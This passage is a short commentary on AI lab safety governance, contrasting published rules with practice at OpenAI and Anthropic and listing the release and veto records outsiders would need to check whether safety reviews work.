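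A company can be more careful than its published rules require, or less careful than they suggest. OpenAI was more careful with GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic delayed the initial training of new advanced models by six weeks after dropping its pledge to pause, and said the decision had nothing to do with any safety incident. But according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, California's attorney general accuses OpenAI of having an internal culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. In September, OpenAI staff also let a training run continue well past the 30 minutes that the company's new rule seems to have allowed.

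To compare the rules with practice, outsiders would need a record of each release decision, including what the Safety Advisory Group recommended, whether leadership agreed, and what evidence was missing at the time. They would also need to know how often reviewers vetoed a run and what happened to those who did. If nobody ever vetoes a run, the safety cases may all have been sound, or the reviewers may have been unwilling to stop a project their colleagues wanted to finish.
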